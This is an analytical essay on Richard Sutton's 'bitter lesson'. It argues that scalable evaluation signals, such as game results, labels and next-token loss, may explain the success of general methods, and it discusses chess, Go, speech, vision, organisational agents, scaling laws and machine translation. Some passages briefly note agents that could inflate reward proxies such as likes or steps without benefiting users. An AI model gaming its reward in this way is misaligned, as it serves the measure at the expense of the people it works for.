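Speech and vision have no rules from which a program could work out the right answer. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Sutton recalls that some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, such as parts of phonemes, that each make certain sounds more likely. Training adjusts their probabilities to fit recordings of speech, usually paired with transcripts.

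Researchers can also use the transcript to score a finished recogniser. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the transcript. If the transcript reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the recogniser produces "the cat sat on a mat", the rate is one in six, or about 17%. A person has to transcribe the recording, but a computer can then compare any number of attempts with the transcript.

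Image recognition works much the same way. In ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, people identified what each picture shows. A network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 for a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.69. At 0.9, it falls to about 0.11.

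Because these labels can be reused, each score takes little human work. Suppose people label 10,000 photographs, and 200 research teams each train a network that goes through the whole set 50 times. The teams get 100 million scores from 10,000 human judgements. But going through the same photographs again gives the network no new information about what dogs look like, and eventually it may memorise the labels. To benefit from much more computation, the teams would need more photographs, which people would have to label.

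The table compares the four cases.

| System | What the score was | What produced it | Cost of one judgement | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess) | Result of the game, or points for features of a position | Rules of chess and a value function written by experts | A tiny amount of computation | About 200 million positions a second |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | Result of the game | Rules of Go | Enough computation to play one game | 4.9 million games |
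| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | Result of the game | Rules of each game | Enough computation to play one game | One result per self-play game |
| Statistical speech recognition | Fit to recorded speech and its transcript | People who transcribed the recordings | Human time once, then a little computation | One transcript per recording, used many times |
| Image recognition | Match with the correct label | People who labelled the images | Human time once, then a little computation | At least one label per image, used many times |

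"Scalable" means something different in chess and Go than in speech and vision. A developer with twice as many computers can produce twice as many new games, complete with results. In speech and vision, the same developer can score twice as many attempts at the existing examples, but needs people to provide new ones. Labels meet the condition that scoring an attempt requires no new human work, but only until the examples run out.

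The score also tracks the real goal more closely in chess and Go than in speech and vision. Winning is the whole goal of a game, and Breunig remarks that it doesn't matter if a chess program finds a way to game the system, because the rules are airtight. A label gives the right answer only for a particular picture. Marcus describes an image recogniser that could identify school buses but failed when one was lying on its side in the snow.

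Marcus also gives a much simpler example, in which a neural network learns to copy binary numbers from training examples that are all even, so they end in 0. When the network later sees 0011, it typically answers 0010. It scored perfectly on the training examples, but none of them tested whether it could copy a final 1. More training on the same examples wouldn't fix this. A better set of examples might, but someone would first have to notice that odd numbers were missing.

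### Human work inside the winning systems

A week after Sutton published his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objected that human work had moved to other parts of these systems, such as the structure of the network. An object can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the designers of convolutional networks, the standard image recognisers at the time, built in the ability to recognise it regardless of position. Brooks thought that making the network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton mentions the same feature, convolution, but as one of the few things that modern networks still build in.

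Training data is the other main place where Brooks finds human work. He cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People wouldn't make that mistake, he argues, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. Brooks says that collecting and labelling enough images for a network to learn this too would be "just as much building knowledge in" as writing a colour-processing stage by hand, and he calls it sleight of hand to claim that the human contribution has gone.

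Labelling differs from hand-building in an important way, because a person can label a stop sign without being able to explain how they recognise it, whereas a programmer has to find a rule that works. Labels also let the learning procedure find features that nobody thought of. A commenter on Brooks's post similarly said that in vision, features learned from data had turned out better than those researchers designed by hand. Sutton's comparison holds if it is only about how to build the recogniser.

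The objection is stronger against the idea that computation alone produced the results. In speech and vision, the evaluation signal contained people's knowledge of what the words were or what the pictures showed, and without it, there would have been no target for the extra computation to optimize. This supports the verifiability reading, but it also suggests that an evaluation signal can build in human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is a much harder case for Brooks, since the only human knowledge in its score was the rules of Go.

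Brooks also had concerns that have little to do with scoring. He noted that Moore's law was slowing, that few organisations could afford to train the largest networks, and that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation while a human brain needs 20. He wanted researchers to compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity. By that measure, a general method could be more accurate and still be the worse choice, even where its results were easy to check.

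### Can the lesson apply to a company?

Marcus and Breunig have both used these examples to argue that the lesson applies more narrowly than Sutton suggests. Marcus emphasises that the domains are closed-ended, while Breunig emphasises that their objectives are easy to quantify. Both descriptions fit all four cases, but they would lead to different predictions elsewhere. Programming is open-ended in that nobody can list all the useful programs in advance, yet a test suite can check many of them automatically. Breunig's criterion would lead us to expect general methods to do well at such tasks, while Marcus's would not.

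The gains from repeated sampling on programming problems support Breunig's criterion, but this evidence is limited. Those problems came with test suites, whereas most working programmers must first find out what their program should do.

Breunig developed his argument in response to Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), Mollick asked whether AI could succeed in companies without anyone understanding how those companies work. He cites Ruthanne Huising's research on teams that mapped their own company's processes and found duplicated work and outputs nobody used. One chief executive put his head on the table when a manager showed him the map.

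Conventional automation would require the company to sort out this mess first. Mollick suggests that it might instead define what a good sales report looks like, train an AI system to produce one, and let the system work out how. He asked two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks independently) for a graph of chess ratings. Manus followed hundreds of lines of hand-written instructions, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent on the quality of its final results. ChatGPT agent found better sources, and when he asked for a working spreadsheet, only Manus's had errors. One informal comparison is weak evidence, but Mollick suspected that ChatGPT agent would also improve faster, because it needed only more chips and examples.

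Mollick limited his suggestion to "any organization that can define quality and provide enough examples". Breunig replied that most organisations he had encountered found it very hard or impossible to define their objectives. Companies often set numerical targets instead, and employees learn to game them. He added that even with a clear definition, the company would have to record the interactions that lead to a good result, or the system could not identify which of them it could change.

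The two writers therefore largely agree that the lesson requires a definition of quality and a supply of examples, but they disagree about how many companies have them. Mollick left open whether organisations would turn out to be like chess or "something fundamentally messier". His conditions include both scoring and data, so even if AI succeeded in companies that met them, it would be hard to tell which had mattered.

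In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Mollick writes that he was wrong to expect that people would have to design how groups of agents work together. His main example is OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 of a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI set the goals and gave the agents little structure, and they did most of the organising themselves. The proof had not been formally accepted when he wrote the article.

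Elaborate human plans for organising the agents turned out to be unnecessary, which is a good example of the bitter lesson. But the agents were trying to prove a precise mathematical statement, and mathematicians can agree on what would count as a proof even if checking one takes a long time. Managers may have no such agreement about what makes a reorganisation good.

The results are less impressive when nobody states the goal. *The Organizational AI Gap*, also by Mollick, describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but when a colleague casually asked about progress on a poster, it shared a draft that the owner wasn't ready to show anyone. Mollick finds that current models often complete the stated task but miss unstated social rules.

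They may miss those rules because tact is hard to score. They might also lack examples of how a particular team behaves, or information about who wants what. The study did not compare the AI teammate with a system of hand-written social rules, which might have done worse. It therefore shows a weakness of current AI, but not that the bitter lesson fails there.

### What a record of wins leaves out

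All four of Sutton's examples are easy to score, which is not very surprising because a history of wins can include only fields where a historian can tell which approach won. If researchers in a field can't agree on what a good result is, they can't show that general methods beat hand-built knowledge there, even if those methods did.

If general methods did better in half of 20 fields with an agreed measure of success and half of 80 fields without one, a historian could record only the 10 wins in the fields with a measure. The record would be the same if general methods never did better in the other 80 fields, so it can't show whether general methods work in fields without a measure.

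This selection effect weakens the argument from Marcus and Breunig, but it doesn't explain everything about the four examples. Comparing finished systems takes far fewer judgements than training them. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games, but 100 games were more than enough to show that it was better than AlphaGo. Similarly, if 400 expert comparisons favoured one system's essays 60% of the time, the result would be unlikely to be chance, because the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But 400 verdicts would be far too few to teach a system to write from scratch by trial and error.

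A field in which experts can make a few hundred reliable but expensive judgements could therefore appear in the history of wins without having a scalable evaluation signal. None of Sutton's four examples is such a field, as the verifiability reading would predict. This is only weak evidence, because four cases are few and Sutton chose them as "some of the most prominent". Fields where results are easy to score may have attracted more researchers and become better known.

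These cases also don't show whether progress depended on scoring or on data, because each system's training examples and scores came from the same source. AlphaGo Zero got both from the rules of Go, which let it generate new positions and work out who won. It showed that a program could do without human games, but it replaced them with millions of its own. A labelled photograph likewise provides both an example and the means of scoring an answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a field with plenty of examples but no right answers attached, or one with very few examples but answers that are easy to score.

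## What Sutton has said about verification, reward and ground truth

Sutton's 2019 essay doesn't mention verification or reward, but he has written and spoken about both elsewhere. In 2001, he argued that an AI system must be able to check its own knowledge. In later papers and interviews, he discussed where rewards come from and whether language models have any standard for judging an output right or wrong. He rarely connects these ideas to the bitter lesson, so they are only indirect evidence of what he took for granted when he wrote the essay.

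### The Verification Principle

In November 2001, Sutton wrote three short essays in four days about who should keep an AI system's knowledge correct. Many researchers were entering this knowledge by hand. In the best-known project, CYC, Doug Lenat's team tried to codify vast amounts of everyday knowledge in a database.

On 12 November 2001, Sutton complained that researchers had come to admire complex systems that worked mainly because their designers had an insight into a particular problem. He thought the real aim of AI was to make the system responsible for its own decisions and organisation. He also asked whether people or the machine should keep the system's knowledge correct, and admitted it was easier for people to fix it themselves.

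In *Verification, The Key to AI* (15 November 2001), Sutton argued that an AI can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He called this the Verification Principle. Otherwise, he said, people have to find and correct the AI's errors, so it can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. His slogan for this was "Never program anything bigger than your head".

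Sutton used chess as an example. Many early programmers told their programs what kind of move to make in each kind of position. But there were too many kinds of position, and the more rules the programmers added, the more the rules interacted in ways nobody expected. Among 100 rules, there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and among 1,000 there are 499,500. The programs became unreliable, needed constant maintenance and soon lost to programs that relied on "brute force" search. Sutton said this was because search programs "don't have to be told what choices to make; they can tell for themselves".

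In 2019, he attributed the same victory to massive search and cheaper computation. The 2001 essay doesn't mention the falling cost of computation, but the two explanations are compatible. A search program benefits from a faster computer because it can compare the extra positions itself, whereas a faster computer does little to help a programmer find the right rules.

Sutton thought that Deep Blue verified its moves through search but never assessed its hand-tuned scoring function. He contrasted it with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's champion backgammon program, which assessed and improved its own scoring function.

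TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, in which a program uses each new estimate to correct the one before. Suppose it puts its chance of winning at 50%, and one move later at 60%. The difference suggests that the earlier estimate was too low, so the program raises it slightly. At the end of the game, the program uses the actual result in place of a new estimate. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton explained that rewards in chess are zero until the game ends. But the value function predicts the final reward, so every rise or fall in it can serve as feedback during the game.

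People also usually program in the effects of each action. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine the result of every move, but someone who takes a bagel to a colleague's office can't be sure she will be there. A program with a perfect scoring function could still choose badly if it was wrong about the consequences of its actions.

Verification can take a lot of work to set up. In his essay of 14 November, Sutton (2001) imagined telling a robot that it can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor. To check this one-line statement, the robot needs routines for finding the stairs, going down them, opening doors and recognising the lunchroom, as well as a separate test of whether it has arrived.

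Sutton distinguished verification from grounding, which connects knowledge to what a machine senses and does. A robot that recognises doorways with a camera has grounded knowledge. But if it identifies something as a doorway and then can't get through, it will make the same mistake again unless a person corrects it. To verify its knowledge, the robot would need a test it can run itself. For example, a robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can improve its own recognition of things to sit on.

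The robot can run the sitting test again and again without fresh human work, which is one important property of a scalable evaluation signal. Sutton required the system to do the checking, but he didn't require the test to be fast or use few resources. A test suite that engineers write and maintain is a verifier, but it only partly satisfies his principle, because the system can't detect when the tests are wrong. Deep Blue likewise couldn't detect errors in its scoring function.

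### Where rewards come from

Twenty years later, in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed that we can understand intelligence, and abilities such as perception and language, as serving to maximise reward. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel must recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals who might steal them.

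In Silver and colleagues' framework, the agent receives a reward from its environment at every step. The environment includes everything outside the part of the agent that makes decisions, even the agent's own body, so the reward comes from the environment by definition. Other people are also part of the environment, and the framework allows for rewards from thumbs-up ratings, surveys or a person whose only standard is "I'll know it when I see it". Silver and colleagues suggest that a person could occasionally inspect a kitchen to determine how clean a robot has left it.

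Their theory therefore requires an evaluation signal, but it doesn't require that signal to be scalable. They write that learning over long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. They don't say how much feedback an agent needs or guarantee how quickly it will learn.

They also argue that the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that earned one point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn to navigate, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation. If so, developers who want general intelligence could reward whatever is easy to measure. This is less helpful to developers who want an agent to do a particular job well, because an agent that is good at collecting pebbles won't necessarily do that job. Pebbles are easy to count, so the example suggests that a simple score could be enough, but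 not that an agent could learn without one.

Hanson asked why the paper didn't explain how an agent builds models of the world. Sutton told AIhub that the paper was about the problem an agent has to solve, and that reward was enough for the problem, "not for the solution". This may explain why his 2019 essay on the bitter lesson doesn't mention reward. The essay compares methods, and he may have thought of reward as part of the problem instead. This is a guess, because neither the paper nor the interview discusses the bitter lesson.

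In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) explain in more practical terms where rewards could come from. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's action without seeing its consequences. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the consequences. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake.

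In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton see no shortage of grounded signals and list more than 20, including profit, exam results and energy consumption. They suggest using a neural network to select and combine these signals according to what a user wants. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reported being. A small amount of human feedback could thus guide a large amount of learning.

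But a grounded reward isn't necessarily a scalable one. If a language student takes an exam every month, a teaching agent gets 12 results a year from that student. It would need about 408,000 students to get as many results in a year as AlphaGo Zero got in about three days. A value function could estimate progress between exams, but the agent would still need exam results to correct it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials, such as those in drug development, take time, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

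Other signals, such as likes or steps, are plentiful, but an agent could increase them without doing the user much good. Silver and Sutton expect users' feedback will often correct a bad reward, although they admit perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

Their history of the field comes close to the verifiability reading. Reinforcement learning mastered many simulated tasks, they write, but didn't move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". One of their main examples of recent progress also has a precise reward. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system. People built that verifier, and AlphaProof didn't have to test whether its verdicts were correct.

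However, Silver and Sutton also say that high-quality human data is running out and that progress requires a new source of data, which experience can provide. This argument is closer to the compute-and-data reading. They don't separate the two explanations, because in their account experience provides both the data and the reward.

### Language models and ground truth

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*) that language models have no goal, so there is no right or wrong thing for them to say. He said they also lack ground truth, meaning something real to check an answer or prediction against. When a model talks to someone, Sutton said, it gets no feedback about what it should have said.

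Patel objected that next-token prediction provides this kind of check, because the model adjusts when its prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. He also said that prediction isn't a goal, because predicting the text doesn't change it.

They disagree partly because they apply different standards. Next-token loss is an evaluation signal, but it measures how well the model matches something a person wrote, and nobody supplies the correct next token once the model is in use. Sutton wants a signal that shows the consequences of the system's actions and remains available throughout its life.

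Patel conceded part of this in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, October 2025). He described imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, where the model's reward depends on how well it predicted the true token. However, he agreed that this isn't ground truth, because the model learns only what a person was likely to say.

Patel had made a better argument during the interview when he said that imitation gives a model a good starting point. A model that has learned from human text gets some answers right, and developers can then train it further on those successes. This is an advantage because neither repeated sampling nor reinforcement learning gets far with a model that always fails. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

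Sutton rejected the idea that imitation provides prior knowledge, arguing that without ground truth there is nothing for that knowledge to be about. He accepted that maths was different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and he thought working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions was more like standard planning than learning how the physical world behaves. He therefore accepted that a language model can have a goal when developers give it one. His objection is strongest for models that only imitate text and for tasks where the system has to discover the consequences of its actions.

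Sutton came closest to connecting evaluation with the bitter lesson when Patel asked what the truly scalable method was. He said that you try things and see what works, and "No one has to tell you". But he said you need a goal first, because otherwise there is no "sense of right or wrong or better or worse". This resembles his 2001 explanation of chess programs. On this view, scalable learning requires some standard of success.

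Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it might be getting nuts, and he would also include some reward for understanding the environment better. The reward doesn't have to come often. When Patel asked about a startup founder who may wait ten years for a payoff, Sutton replied that a value function solves this problem, because whenever the founder makes progress, the estimated chance of success goes up, and that increase rewards the steps that led to it.

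So Sutton doesn't see rare rewards as a fundamental obstacle, although the verifiability reading might suggest that he does. But the method works only if the estimates are reasonably accurate. A chess program can correct its estimates over millions of games, whereas a founder with a 40-year career has time for only four ten-year attempts. The founder would have to rely heavily on other people's experience or on earlier signs of progress, such as sales.

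Sutton also thinks that agents learn most of what they know from seeing what their actions do, rather than from reward. Patel doubted that reward could carry enough information to teach a new employee everything about a company and its clients. Sutton answered, "We learn from all the data". An agent predicts what an action will do, sees what happens and corrects its model of the world. He described reward as a "small, crucial part" of that model.

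Prediction errors are also a scalable evaluation signal, because each new observation shows whether the last prediction was right, without a person having to label it. They measure how well an agent understands the world, but they don't determine which outcomes it should pursue. Silver and colleagues likewise wrote in 2021 that prediction alone gives an agent no principle for choosing actions.

### Who judges the data?

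Patel also asked Sutton whether language models follow the bitter lesson. Sutton said they use massive computation but also contain a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, partly because those systems could get more data than people can provide. If that happened, he said, it would be another instance of the lesson.

Sutton was more definite in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from experience, so both had a commercial interest in the limits of language models. Sutton described these models as a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He said they made enormous scaling with computation possible, but the internet is finite, and relying too much on human knowledge eventually holds them back.

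This argument is about the supply of data, not scoring. But when Sutton summarised the lesson as a preference for methods that scale with computation, Alfred Lin, one of the hosts, added "Rather than scaling with data", and Sutton changed this to "Rather than scaling with human input". Human input could mean the text people write or their judgements of a system's answers, so his wording could refer to either data or scoring.

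Sonya Huang, the other host, asked whether synthetic data could replace the missing human text. Sutton called it "a big mistake", because any simulated world is far smaller and less accurate than the real one. Javed, not Sutton, raised the problem of evaluation. He said he could easily write a program that produced a lot of harmful synthetic data, so human experts had to decide which data was good, which made them the bottleneck.

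Huang asked whether the loss curve already decided this, since it shows how much a model improves with each dataset. Javed asked in response who would generate the data if all the engineers went on holiday. This doesn't really answer her question about judging data. A computer can rank datasets by how well the resulting models do on a fixed test, although people still have to choose a test that reflects what they want.

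Javed had a stronger case for skills that nobody has mastered yet. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what realistic training data looks like, whereas the drone could collect its own by flying. Huang countered that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep checking the simulation against the real world and correcting it, and he wanted the agent to do that itself.

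Sutton has a similar concern about planning. He told Sequoia Capital that no system had learned a model of the world and then planned with it, because in games and maths people already know what each move or operation does. This is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero planned with a model it had learned. Javed narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system discovered for itself. In 2001, Sutton had complained that people entered the consequences of actions by hand.

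Sutton also said that during post-training, the further training that follows pre-training, people made sure a language model's knowledge was correct and then froze it. This is close to his objection to CYC 25 years earlier. But his account of language models overlooks training with automatic checkers, where people build the checker and don't have to judge each answer.

### Reading the premise back into the 2019 essay

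Sutton accepts the conceptual claim that search and learning need some standard of success. His 2001 account of chess also gives some support to the explanatory claim, because he attributes the success of search to programs that could judge their own moves. But his requirement is that a system be able to check itself against its search or its experience. This is stricter than requiring a verifier, because the system should also be able to correct the standards it uses, but looser in that the checks can be slow, rare or hard to set up.

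Sutton used the lack of verification as an argument against hand-built knowledge. People can enter "Birds have wings" into a database, but the system can't check whether it is true, so people have to maintain every fact. On his view, general methods work poorly in a field without good checks, but hand-built systems there would also remain small and unreliable. His principle therefore doesn't imply the scope claim, that hand-built knowledge keeps its advantage where scalable signals are missing.

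Some evidence suggests that he still had this principle in mind in 2019. He told Sequoia Capital that the bitter lesson came from decades of observation and owed at least as much to the period of symbolic AI he had lived through. CYC was one of the best-known symbolic AI projects. The 2001 and 2019 essays both use chess to argue against relying on human knowledge. He may have taken for granted that search and learning could check their own results.

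But this is an inference, because the 2019 essay doesn't even state the principle of self-checking. Sutton had that explanation available but gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason. In 2025, Patel summarised the lesson as the claim that researchers' hand-tuning scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed without adding any condition about verification. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that doesn't necessarily apply to the next 70. Someone can observe a pattern correctly without knowing all the conditions that produced it, so Sutton's beliefs can't settle whether the successes he described depended on scalable scores.

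## Language-model pre-training as a test of the two readings

Language is the strongest apparent counterexample to the verifiability reading. No program can reliably tell a good essay from a dull one, or a faithful translation from a misleading one, yet general methods have replaced hand-built knowledge in language as thoroughly as they did in chess. For decades, linguists wrote grammars and dictionaries for computers to follow. Today's language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn to predict each next token in a huge body of text, and nobody grades their predictions by hand.

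Pre-training does, however, use a score for every token. Whether pre-training counts against the verifiability reading depends on what this score measures and how much of its success comes from the text itself.

### The score in next-token prediction

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. For a text of T tokens, the average loss is

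L = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, P is the model's probability for it given all the earlier tokens, and Σ adds up the T positions. The natural logarithm gives the loss in units called nats.

Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "The ship sailed into the harbour". If it gives "harbour" a probability of 0.25, its loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. This is the same loss that image recognisers use, with the next token in place of a human label.

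The pre-training objective is also closely related to a reward, as Patel noted and as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) works out in more detail. If the model picked one token at random according to its probabilities, and received 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be p, the probability of the right token. Pre-training instead raises ln p, whose slope is 1/p times that of p. When p is 0.25, the push towards the right token is four times as strong. When p is 0.001, it is a thousand times as strong, whereas a model that learned only from rewards would need about a thousand attempts to receive its first one. Pre-training can raise p without first guessing correctly because the text contains the right token.

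Next-token loss easily meets the first three conditions for a scalable evaluation signal. Once the model has made its prediction, scoring it takes one logarithm. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, each of which provided a score. That is about 1,400 times the roughly 980 million position targets estimated for AlphaGo Zero. No one had to label the text, because people had already written it for their own purposes.

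The fourth condition, that the score tracks the real goal, is the difficult one. The loss on new text measures exactly how well a model predicts text, but if the goal is to write a good essay, it measures only resemblance to what somebody wrote. If the recorded essay says "the harvest failed", a model that assigns more probability to "the crops failed" gets a worse score, even though the two sentences are equally good. A model also gets a better score for predicting a popular myth that the essay contains.

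### Does a lower loss make a better model?

The best early evidence comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Both took about the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla might have been trained on some of those documents, so they put more weight on other tests.

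On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% without any worked examples, against Gopher's 29.5%. The model that predicted text better also repeated fewer misconceptions, although the loss did not specifically penalise them.

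Toxicity, however, did not improve. Hoffmann and colleagues used an automatic classifier to rate the toxicity of 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, and they concluded that toxicity is largely independent of the loss. This makes sense if the training text contains plenty of insults, because a better model of that text would reproduce them too.

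These results are old, and much stronger models have followed, but few later comparisons hold computation constant as neatly. The results are awkward to use against the verifiability reading because exams like MMLU have answer keys. They show that learning to predict text helps with checkable tasks that were never part of the training score, but they don't directly show that it helps with essays. Testing that requires people to compare essays written by finished models.

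### Data as a separate limit

Chinchilla tested a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. An earlier law, published by Kaplan and others in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but give it only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and token count should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the adjustments to the model's weights shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they should have.

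The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from limited training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in the original constants. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658) imply a ratio of about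 20.

With these constants, the formula gives the following losses in nats:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model | No limit | 300 billion | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 |

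A developer with only 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla by building a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters, but training it would take nearly seven times as much computation. With that much data, no increase in size would bring the loss below 1.949. On this formula, making up for missing data takes more and more computation, until no amount is enough. The falling cost of computation therefore can't fully explain progress in language, since developers also needed more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computation.

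This favours the version of the compute-and-data reading that treats data as a cause in its own right, but it doesn't show that scoring is irrelevant, because every new token adds both an example and a score. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the term B/Dᵝ to the limited number of training steps as well as the limited sample of text. They trained each model for less than one full pass through the dataset, so the formula can't predict what happens when a developer runs out of new text and reuses the same pages.

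Later work has made the exact numbers less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys over 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula. On one collection of training runs, its errors in predicting the loss for larger models or more data were less than half as large, though it did little better when extrapolating furthest. The floor of 1.949 depends on the formula, so it is best taken as an illustration.

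According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers train some small models on far more text than this because a small model costs less to run afterwards. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. "Data" in the compute-and-data reading therefore can't just mean the number of tokens, and someone or something has to judge which text is better.

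### Translation before BLEU

General methods began to replace hand-built knowledge in language processing long before Chinchilla, and machine translation is one of the clearest cases. Rule-based systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote for each pair of languages. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to build systems that learned instead from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), mainly the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The project grew out of IBM's speech group under Frederick Jelinek. Anna Rogers's ICLR Blogposts essay on the lesson quotes his remark that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

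To translate a French sentence f, IBM's system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) is higher for fluent English, and P(f | e), the probability of the French given the English, is higher for English that matches the original.

The system learned P(f | e) by finding which words tend to appear together in translated pairs. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the dog" with "le chien" and "the bread" with "le pain". In a simple version of the method, it starts by giving each of the three French words a probability of 1/3 as the translation of "the". But "le" appears alongside "the" in both pairs, while "chien" and "pain" appear once each. After one round of training, the probability of "le" rises to 1/2 and the others fall to 1/4 each, and further rounds widen the gap.

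Nobody scored the system's own translations during this training. The system adjusted its probabilities to make the recorded French more likely, much as a language model adjusts its parameters to make the next token more likely. IBM also introduced BLEU, the best-known automatic measure of translation quality, but only in 2002, after statistical translation had developed for more than a decade without it.

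BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in human translations, so it isn't a verifier of quality either. If the human version is "The minister refused to answer" and the machine produces "The minister declined to reply", the meaning is the same, but only three of the machine's five words and one of its four two-word sequences match.

However, the clearest victories over rule-based systems came after 2002. BLEU made it easy to compare many versions of a program without asking people to read the translations, and from 2003 developers could tune the weights of a system's main components directly to raise its BLEU score. In 2007 Google replaced the rule-based software behind most of its translation service with its own statistical system. So the history shows that general methods could learn to translate without an automatic measure of quality, but not that they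 would have beaten rule-based systems as soon or as clearly without one.

Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, argues that the hand-built systems fell behind because of the amount of human work they needed. Linguists had to write every grammar rule and dictionary entry, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-marked grammar, took years to build. Statistical methods spread such work over a whole training set and then needed only computation.

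Coppola points out that formal systems of logic had the advantage that a program could check their conclusions and consistency. They still failed, so a good checker was not enough for progress while people had to enter everything it checked. He proposes that language models now do the annotation and a logical system check it. His own tests are small, with the grammar correctly handling 33 sentences that had already been disambiguated. Consistency is also a weak test, because a set of false statements can be consistent.

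### Whose knowledge is in the text?

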